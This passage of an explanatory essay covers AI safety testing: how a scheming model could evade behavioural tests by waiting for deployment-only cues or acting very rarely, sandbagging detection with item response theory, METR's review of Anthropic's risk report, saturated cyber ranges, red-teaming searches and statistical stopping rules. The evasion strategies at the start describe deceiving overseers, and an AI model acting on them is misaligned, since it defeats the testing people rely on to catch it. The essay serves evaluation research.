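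A scheming model could wait for situations that testers can't fake. It might act only when its context is a million tokens long and contains both research papers written after its release and a history of actions it would have taken itself. A deployment simulation wouldn't meet the last condition, because another model wrote the earlier replies.

A schemer could also act so rarely that the tests will probably miss it, even if it can't tell tests from real use. Redwood Research assumes that a developer can test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive after release. For a model that will receive 100 million inputs, that means 100,000 tests. A schemer that acts at random on one in 33 million inputs has a 95% chance of acting at least once after release, but only a 0.3% chance of doing so during the tests. Rare accidental failures are hard to find for the same reason, but a schemer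 chooses how rarely it acts.

Searching harder with powerful automated attacks can make almost any model misbehave, so a failure may be weak evidence of scheming. If the attack finds nothing, the developer still has to decide whether it would have caught a schemer. Planted schemers might help to answer that, but Redwood Research doubts that anyone could be confident enough that real schemers would behave like them. Training a model to resist the red-teamers' prompts makes schemers even harder to detect, because a schemer might learn from the training what tests look like.

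### How strong the argument is

The factor of 20 depends on the starting probability. If a developer had good reason to put the chance of scheming at 2%, a factor of 2 would be enough to bring it down to about 1%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely scheming was to begin with, which behavioural tests can't settle.

Weaker sources of evidence could also add up, since five independent tests with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 32. But the tests would have to be independent for schemers, and a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise the other four. A different kind of evidence is more promising. In the auditing game at Anthropic, the teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, and Redwood Research's objections to behavioural tests don't cover that kind of evidence. But Taylor and colleagues' auditors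 also looked inside the models, and the models' odd habits misled them.

Another reply is that both strategies are hard to carry out, because the schemer has to work them out and then follow them reliably, usually in fresh conversations with no memory of the last one. An early schemer might be careless, and Redwood Research agrees that simple traps could catch it. But according to the essay, it is fairly likely that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society will be capable of this reasoning. Evaluators can test for the ability directly, as Google DeepMind did in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such tests support a claim only about models that lack the ability, and a model could sandbag them too.

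The rare-failure strategy works poorly for a model that will have only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because it would have to pass most of them up. Developers can then concentrate on guarding those few occasions, and can keep testing the model after release, using real inputs to build the tests. Redwood Research prefers safety arguments of this sort, in which developers try to show that a model couldn't do serious damage even if it were scheming. It still recommends some red-teaming, because a clear failure could be very strong evidence that something is wrong. Its argument that clean behavioural tests alone can support only limited conclusions is persuasive, though its estimates of 2 and 10 are judgements that nobody has measured.

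### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to make an argument of this kind in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

One of the report's main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together, they can support the stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic also lists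 as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

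METR's doubt is about the detection rate of Anthropic's methods. METR did accept the part of the argument that rests on the models' limited capability, but that part will weaken as models improve.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change.

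Outside evaluators have since arranged to examine OpenAI's tests more closely. On 13 November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announced a six-week project to check how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating on graded tasks. Three days later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. Their work will include investigating whether the company's evaluations can get a model to reveal attempts at subversion, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts.

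## Raising the difficulty when every test is passed

Planted faults can show that a set of tests misses too much, but evaluators still have to come up with better tests. If every system passes, the obvious remedy is harder tests. Exam designers have long had the same problem, and AI evaluators now borrow their methods for deciding how hard the next question should be.

### How much an easy item reveals

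Item response theory is the statistical theory behind examinations such as the GRE, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. It gives each question, or item, a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each test-taker an ability θ. The chance that the test-taker passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time. The item's discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. On a safety benchmark, the test-takers are models, a pass is a safe answer, and "ability" is the tendency to answer safely.

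One result on an item provides this much information about ability:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The chance of passing, P, rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and a single result has a variance of P(1 − P). Information is a signal-to-noise ratio, the square of the rate divided by the variance. It is greatest when P is 50%, where the result is hardest to predict.

| Chance of passing | P(1 − P) | Items needed to match one item at 50% |
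|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

Suppose two models are one unit apart in ability and each item has a discrimination of 1. If the weaker model passes an item 50% of the time, the stronger passes it 73% of the time, so a pass favours the stronger model by a factor of 1.46. If the weaker model passes an item 99% of the time, the stronger passes it 99.6% of the time, so a pass favours the stronger model by a factor of only 1.006. A failure on the easy item would be more informative, but even the weaker model fails it only 1% of the time.

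When nearly every system gets the top result, a test is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Collecting items with a 50% pass rate isn't enough to fix this. If a grader marks answers to an item at random, models will pass half the time whatever their ability, so the item has zero discrimination and provides no information.

### The staircase procedure

The simplest way to keep a test near the informative level is to make it harder after each pass and easier after each failure. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described this method in 1948 for finding how hard a blow sets off an explosive. The tester drops a weight on a sample, then uses a lower height for the next drop if the sample explodes and a greater height if it doesn't. Hearing tests work similarly.

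For attacks on a chatbot, the levels might be increasing amounts of computing power for the attacker:

1. Start with an attack of moderate strength.
2. If the model resists, move up one level. If it fails, move down one.
3. Record every level at which the direction changes.
4. After a fixed number of changes, average the recorded levels.

Suppose a model resists at levels 3, 4 and 5, fails at 6, resists at 5, fails at 6 and then at 5, resists at 4 and 5, and fails at 6. The direction changes at levels 6, 5, 6, 4 and 6. Their average, 5.4, is an estimate of the level at which the model fails half the time, because moves up and down are equally likely there. A long clean record can build up only if the testers run out of harder levels.

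Developers usually want to know where failures become rare, and testers can aim for that point by requiring several passes in a row before each increase in difficulty. If they require two, the difficulty settles where the system passes 71% of tests. Requiring ten raises that to 93%, and reaching 99% would take 69. The staircase therefore finds a system's limit quickly, but using it to show that the system hardly ever fails takes much longer.

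It also assumes that a system that resists a strong attack will resist a weaker one. Since that isn't always true of language models, testers should still try some easy attacks after moving on to hard ones.

### Computerised adaptive testing

Computerised adaptive testing replaces the fixed ladder with a large bank of items of known difficulty. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes how to apply it to language models:

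1. Give the whole bank to many models, and use their answers to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Begin testing a new model with a rough estimate of its ability, such as the average.
3. Choose the item that gives the most information at that estimate.
4. Run the item and update the estimate with Bayes' theorem.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the uncertainty falls below a limit set in advance.

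Using items matched to a model's ability can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the initial uncertainty about the model's ability has a standard deviation of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 2. An item that the model passes half the time adds one unit of information, so ten such items reduce the standard deviation to about 0.3. The same reduction would take about 250 items that the model passes 99% of the time.

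*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) followed a model through its training and found that the most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, changed drastically as the model improved. A fixed selection of items that worked well for last year's models can therefore be far too easy for this year's.

### The AI Security Institute's study

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, is the largest study of this kind for safety benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. The benchmarks cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, and telling the truth. Each model answered each item once, and the benchmark's own judge scored the answer. The researchers dropped items that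 every model passed or every model failed, since those couldn't distinguish between models.

They then estimated item difficulties from three-quarters of the models and tried short tests on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. For three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, about ten adaptively chosen items (97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmark) estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Careful selection is therefore most valuable when each item is expensive, such as a simulated cyberattack.

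Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that models do not fall on a single scale from unsafe to safe. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusals, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. An evaluator who keeps making the harmful requests harder to refuse, and never checks harmless ones, may favour models that refuse everything.

The same statistics can reveal when a model is acting safer in a test than it usually does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced this behavior by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, a word that more often means hiding an ability. Some models were cautious throughout, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

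One check looks for odd patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, it caught 90% of the runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary, more cautious one. A second check, which compares the model's estimated ability with its past record, caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Together, the checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

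These cases were easy because the models were following an instruction and nobody had trained them to evade the checks. The second check also requires an earlier record of the model behaving normally, which doesn't exist if the model has recognised every test since its release.

The difficulty estimates also have problems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks often differ from human tests in having few test-takers, many items and skewed abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues encountered this problem on AdvBench. The 25 items estimated to be most discriminating using half of the models kept only 28% of that estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

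A short test also has the weaknesses of the full one. If a new model passes every item in the bank, adaptive testing will show this quickly, but measuring how far the model is above the hardest item requires harder items.

### How evaluators replaced cyber tests in 2026

Tests of hacking ability needed replacing more than once during 2026. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from that year's Stanford AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

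Anthropic reached that point with Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model mostly saturated the company's benchmarks, so they had it look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The model can't have memorised vulnerabilities that nobody had found, and heavily audited programs have few easy flaws left, which keeps the difficulty high. The model found the FFmpeg flaw that years of fuzzing had missed and thousands of others that Anthropic believes are serious.

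Searching for unknown flaws is an imperfect test because nobody knows how many there are to find. If a model finds none, it may lack the skill, or the software may have no flaws. Once the developers have fixed and published a flaw, it is also no longer useful for testing whether later models can find something new.

A compromise is to keep rebuilding a benchmark from recently discovered vulnerabilities, whose answers are known but are less likely to be in a model's training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version leaves plenty of room to distinguish models. However, the 61-point gap doesn't measure how much harder the new vulnerabilities are, because the model may also have remembered some of the old ones.

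*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, shows how a ceiling affects comparisons. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Since no model can score above 100%, the true improvement could be small or huge. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. This test had room to record a gain, so the near-tie is much better evidence that evasion had hardly improved.

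AISI has repeatedly built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Setting | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones | The same network | A newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | The newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
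| December | Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

The designers of earlier ranges left a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the newest range has stronger security and no such path. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer". Both Astra models solved it in every completed run the first time AISI used it.

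The test was somewhat easier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The next version will test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately.

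Both Astra models succeeded in every run (12 of 12 and 11 of 11), so their success rates can't show which is better, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can therefore still get some use out of a saturated test while they build its replacement.

### What a test that is too hard conceals

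A test that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model passes, since P(1 − P) is close to zero in both cases. The consultancy Booz Allen ran into both problems in one study. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, all the models scored near the top when the company had planted the flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library, even though one had analysed the vulnerable component correctly.

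GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on Zero Energy is similarly hard to interpret. If Sol had twelve attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, failing all of them would rule out only success rates above about 22%. According to Thesis9, AISI also acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) or different prompting.

Partial-progress scores help by recording how far each attempt got. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at every step, and the run ends at the first failure.

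| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing a run | Chance of at least one finish in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |

The first three models would most likely all score zero in ten runs, but the average number of steps would show that they are far apart. It would also show progress from 70% to 90% long before any model finished.

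The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that in April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos was the first model to finish all 32, so counting only full completions would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step. The number of completed steps was still rising when the models reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so the scores depended partly on the token limit.

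Knowing where a model stopped can matter as much as knowing how far it got. Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial equipment. Its score of zero was therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack that equipment. A newer version solved the range a month later.

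Steps are easy to count when the designers have planned the route, but much harder to count on a network like Zero Energy, where a model may take a path nobody foresaw. Anthropic avoids this problem by grading results. Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and rated the worst crash each model caused, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused well over 200 crashes at the two lowest tiers but only one at tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a test that counted only full control, even though it could find the crashes from which such attacks start.

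Even so, Opus 4.6's single tier 3 crash was little indication that the next model would reach tier 5 ten times. Partial scores work best when each step requires similar skills to the last. If the final step requires a very different skill, a model can complete all the other steps for years without getting any closer to the last one, or it can suddenly gain that skill and finish.

### Searching for new failing cases

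Harder tests can also come from deliberately searching for cases that the current system fails. In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write statements to fool a language model that was judging whether each one followed from a short text. Other people checked that the model was wrong, so that mistaken or nonsensical examples didn't count as failures. The researchers then trained stronger models, partly on these examples, and had people try to fool those, for three rounds in all, so the test got harder as the models improved.

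Programs can search on a much larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions written without further guidance produced offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the question-writing model for drawing out offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. But a program rewarded only for finding failures tends to keep returning to one weakness, and most of these questions were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

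Searchers therefore need a way to spread their effort. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, Carlini and colleagues had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, then assigned each agent a different file so that hundreds of agents wouldn't report the same flaw. People are still useful for finding new kinds of failure. In the competition, for example, participants broke defences that automated attacks could not. Programs can then produce thousands of variations on what people find.

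Developers often train the next model on the failures a search has found, so a clean record on those cases shows only that the training worked. To test whether the model learned anything more general, evaluators need to keep whole families of failures out of training, because a paraphrase of a training example is hardly a new test. They also need to search the new model for failures afresh, just as attackers have to adapt to each defence.

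### Why difficulty needs a threat model

If testers raise the difficulty without limit, even acceptable systems will eventually fail, just as they would if an attacker had unlimited tries. A failure matters for a release decision only if the test resembles something that could happen in use.

The levels should therefore follow a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, what they want and what resources they have. Suppose a developer expects attacks from criminals with public tools and $10,000 to spend. If its model resists them but fails against specialists who spend $1 million, it has a margin of safety. The same result would be alarming for a model that foreign intelligence services are likely to attack. Developers should fix the levels before they see any results, because otherwise they could require only what their model had already passed.

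OpenAI sets such a level for dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy was a reasonable test of this because the network was hardened, there was no planted route, and the model had no human help. We could learn more about real attacks from a harder range with active defenders, but a model wouldn't need to pass it to meet OpenAI's definition.

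Evaluators also need tests below the threshold. By the P(1 − P) formula, a task at the threshold gives almost no information about a model far below it, so a developer who uses only that task may get no warning before a model succeeds. Tests above the threshold are useful too, because threats change. The median cost of taking over Zero Energy fell by about 60% from one Astra model to the next. An attack that only a government can afford when a developer writes its threat model may be within a criminal's budget before the developer revises it.

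### Why failures found by search are not rates in use

When Perez and colleagues changed how they searched for failures in a chatbot, its rate of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, although the chatbot itself stayed the same. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would have received an offensive reply, because a search for failures is designed to find unusual inputs. A more effective search produces results that resemble ordinary use even less.

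A search for failures can exaggerate how often a model fails on the prompts it finds. Suppose a model fails on each of 10,000 prompts about once in 100 tries. Running every prompt once will produce about 100 failures. If an evaluator collects those 100 prompts into a harder test, the model will fail on only about one of them the next time, because they were no harder than the rest. Running each prompt several more times helps distinguish the prompts the model often fails on from those it failed on by chance.

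Good results on hard tests also need careful reading. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on those attacks, but the other 8.5% is not the share of real hacking requests that would succeed. To judge whether the improvement extends to new attacks, a reader would need to know whether Astra was trained on attacks similar to those in the tests.

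Costs can mislead in the same way. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, although it also produced several dozen other findings.

To estimate how often failures will happen in use, evaluators have to sample real inputs or correct the search's results by importance sampling. Most searches don't record the information needed for that correction, but developers can still use the failures a search finds to decide what to fix.

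## Deciding when testing may stop

Testers can always run another test or build a harder attack, so they have to decide when to stop. If they base that decision on the results so far, they will tend to stop when the results look good.

Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses and its testers want 300 clean tests in a row. A single attempt has about a 5% chance of succeeding. But if they restart the count after every failure and change nothing else, they are certain to get their run eventually, after about 1,940 tests on average. A report of only the last 300 tests would look the same as one on a safe system.

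Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, also warn that a nuclear reactor's protection software will eventually pass a test if engineers repeat the test often enough, whatever the software's true failure rate. Ordinary significance tests have a similar weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who keeps checking the p-value and stops once it looks significant is sure to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

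The remedy is to choose the stopping rule before seeing any results and to count every test. Testers can then calculate in advance how often the rule would pass an unsafe system. Kaur recommends that developers also publish which harms they will test for, what rates they want to detect, how they will sample and what results would count as a pass.

### Wald's two boundaries

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of tests, but this wastes effort when the early results are already decisive. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative, the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester updates a likelihood ratio after every result and stops when the ratio reaches one of two boundaries.

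Suppose a failure rate of one in 100 is unsafe and one in 1,000 is acceptable. The tester will accept a 1% risk of passing the unsafe system and a 1% risk of rejecting the acceptable one.

1. Start the ratio of "unsafe" to "acceptable" at 1.
2. After a clean test, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After a failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
3. If the ratio falls to 1/100, pass the system. If it rises to 100, reject it. Otherwise, run another test.

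(Wald's usual approximation puts the boundaries at 1/99 and 99, which makes almost no difference.)

With no failures, the system passes after 509 tests. Each failure adds about 254 to the number of clean tests required, and three failures in the first 250 tests are enough for rejection. A plan with a fixed number of tests and the same two risks would need about 1,160 tests, while Wald's plan needs roughly 670 on average if the system is acceptable. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other plan with the same risks needs fewer tests on average.

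The 1% risks apply only at the two chosen failure rates. A system with a rate between them, failing about once in 255 uses, would pass roughly half the time. Like the rule of three, this rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the oracle catches every failure.

### Checking after every result

Wald's test belongs to a family of methods that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system fails less often than the unsafe rate of one in 100. Each clean test multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, and each failure divides it by 10. If the system fails once in 100 uses, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is exactly 1.

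A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. This is Ville's inequality. Because it covers the whole game, the tester may check the gambler's money after every test and stop once it reaches $100. Here that takes 509 clean tests, as before, because the gambler's money is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. A similar method produces a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, updated after every result, that all hold at once with a chosen probability.

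Under Ville's inequality, evaluators may stop testing at any time, but *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that the inequality doesn't by itself justify changing the later experiment. Evaluators who make their attacks harder after each pass therefore need a game that stays fair whichever test they choose next.

Zhou and colleagues designed a stopping rule for auditors who choose each test based on earlier answers. The auditor looks for a weak spot, meaning a group of inputs that makes up more than some minimum share of use and on which the system's average score is below a set limit. The rule has one boundary for concluding that a weak spot exists and another for concluding that the system has passed this auditor's search. The auditor can reach the first boundary at any time, but can reach the second only after using up a budget of tests set in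 advance, because the search might still find a weak spot on the last attempt. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do usefully better.

One trial of this approach used a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that learned from earlier answers concentrated on the weak categories and found the problem sooner than most auditors with fixed plans. In a separate simulation, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak spot. The better auditors needed far more tests to pass a system without one, so a quick pass may indicate a weak auditor.

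### When new kinds of failure dry up

Developers of complicated agents rarely see a clean record. They find failures, fix them and want to know how many kinds of failure they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this for a fixed number of tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a version that a developer can check after every session.

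In this method, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below some limit. Early sessions produce many new kinds, which would ruin a gambler who staked everything at the start, so the gambler divides the stake among bets that begin at different times. The developer decides what counts as new. One sensible definition is a failure that no existing fix would prevent.

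Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of seeing a new kind of failure began at about 15%. With a limit of 10% on that chance, the rule stopped testing after an average of 3,045 sessions. When a cheap automated judge labelled most sessions and only a sample got a reliable label, the number of reliable labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

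Li and colleagues also prove that the rule always stops testing eventually, provided the set of possible outputs is countable, as it is for text. This may take a very long time if the true chance of a new failure settles just below the limit. The rule also treats all failures alike, and they acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from a failure that is too rare to detect and could do unlimited harm.

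### Weighing bugs against delay

In 1988, S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows proposed that software testing should stop when another day of it costs more than it is likely to save. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note with the same title as their paper, works through a simple case. A day of testing costs f, including the cost of releasing later. Fixing a bug after release costs c more than fixing it before. Testers find each remaining bug at a rate μ per day, so if R bugs remain, another day should find about μR of them and save cμR. Testing is no longer worth its cost when R falls to f/(cμ).

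Nobody knows R, but after t days the testers should have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of all the bugs. If they have found k, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) remain, so they should stop as soon as

(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k

In the note's example, the program has 1,250 bugs, μ is about 0.02 and a day of testing costs as much as five late fixes. The testers stop on day 82 with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If a day cost only as much as one late fix, they would stop around day 160 with about 50 left.

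Releasing a program that probably has 261 bugs is reasonable if the bugs cost little. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows also count customers' dissatisfaction as a cost of release. But the formula doesn't help with a clean record. If k is zero, the condition is true on the first day, so under the formula testers who have found nothing should stop at once, even if their tests couldn't have found anything. The approximation assumes many bugs, and the testers have to learn μ from the bugs they find.

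### Clean tests after a failure

A reactor's protection system can't be released with a known fault, however minor. The operator in Littlewood and Wright's example wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, that takes 4,602 tests without a failure. If the software fails during testing, the engineers fix the fault and start again. The regulator had thought it cautious to treat the repaired software as new and require the same number of failure-free tests.

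Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. Software that first fails on the 1,000th demand needs 5,635 further clean tests, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality, while software that first fails on the 4,602nd needs only 2,033. They give no credit for repairing the fault, since it may have contributed very little to the total failure rate.

They prefer a different target, a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. This also takes 4,602 tests if there are no failures, but after a failure the next run of tests is always longer than the last.

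| Failures so far | Total tests for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total tests for a 99% chance of surviving 46 demands | The same, with the worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 4 | 11,600 | 23,107 | 123,607 |

The stricter target also largely solves the problem of repeated attempts. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the first test under either target. Allowing up to two failures raises its chance of passing to about 2% under the first target, but only to 1.05% under the stricter one. Littlewood and Wright admit that neither calculation allows for a repair that makes the software worse.

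The last column uses Salako and Muhammad's conservative method, in which the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. These probabilities match the uniform prior, but the method assumes the worst prior consistent with them, which is much less favourable than the uniform one. It therefore requires about ten times as many tests when there are no failures.

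Vaguer beliefs can make the target unreachable. Suppose the middle range runs up to one in 1,000 instead. After one failure, the worst prior puts all the belief in the lowest range on a perfect system, which the failure has ruled out. It puts all the belief in the middle range on a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000. Software with that rate has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands without failure, so no number of clean tests can raise the worst-case figure to 99%. The assessor would need better evidence from outside the tests.

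### How much evidence the costs require

For a harmful AI system, the important costs are those of releasing it if it is unsafe and delaying it if it is safe. Let L be the first cost divided by the second. Releasing is the better choice if the probability of danger times L is no more than the probability of safety, which means that the odds of danger are at most 1/L. A clean record multiplies the earlier odds by its likelihood ratio, so it justifies release if

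likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds of danger)

In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds, so the ratio has to fall to 1/100. The middle column gives the number of clean tests the regulator then needs to tell a harm rate from half that rate. The last column gives the number needed if an unsafe release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay.

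| Harm rate | Clean tests, L = 100 | Clean tests, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 1,829 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 18,407 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 184,193 |

Making the mistake 100 times worse only doubles the number of tests needed, because each clean test multiplies the odds of danger by the same factor. The starting odds also matter. With L at 100 and an initial 10% chance of danger, a rate of one in 1,000 would require 4,813 clean tests.

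The threshold can also serve as one of Wald's stopping boundaries. The regulator may check the ratio after every test, because a system with the higher harm rate has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1/100. A failure doubles the ratio, and if the higher rate is one in 1,000, it takes about 1,390 more clean tests to offset that failure.

People will disagree about L and the prior odds, and a developer eager to release can choose values that favor release. That is a reason to publish the values before testing, when nobody yet knows which ones would allow the product to be released.

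### The objection that no test is ever enough

If every pass leads to a harder test, a developer can fairly complain that only a failure will end the testing. When an evaluator responds to every clean result by doubting the test, no result can show that the system is safe, and the tests no longer provide evidence about it.

The complaint is right that tests should not keep getting harder without limit. After a pass, testers need a harder test only if they have a specific reason to think the last one was too easy, such as that it missed planted faults or that attackers in the threat model could do more than the testers did. Once they have dealt with those reasons, a general feeling that someone cleverer might succeed is not enough to justify more testing.

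Testing can also end without a pass if the developer declares that clean results can't certify the system, as Kaur recommends for very rare harms. Sometimes testers can tell this before they start. Salako and Zhao call testing futile if the tests may be correlated and the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system.

A fixed stopping rule can also cause problems, because testers may discover halfway through that their grader is broken or their threat model is out of date. They should then be free to make the rule stricter, but not to relax it after seeing results, since that would again let them stop when the results happen to look good.

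### A rule that can end

These methods cover different weaknesses, so a workable rule needs several conditions. Before testing begins, the developer sets a threshold for each of the four conditions below, and testing stops when all of them are met.

1. The tests find planted faults at a stated rate.
2. The testers have tried the next difficulty level, up to the highest in the threat model, and the system has passed.
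3. New findings have dried up, so that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a stated limit.
4. The sample is large enough to meet the threshold set by the costs.

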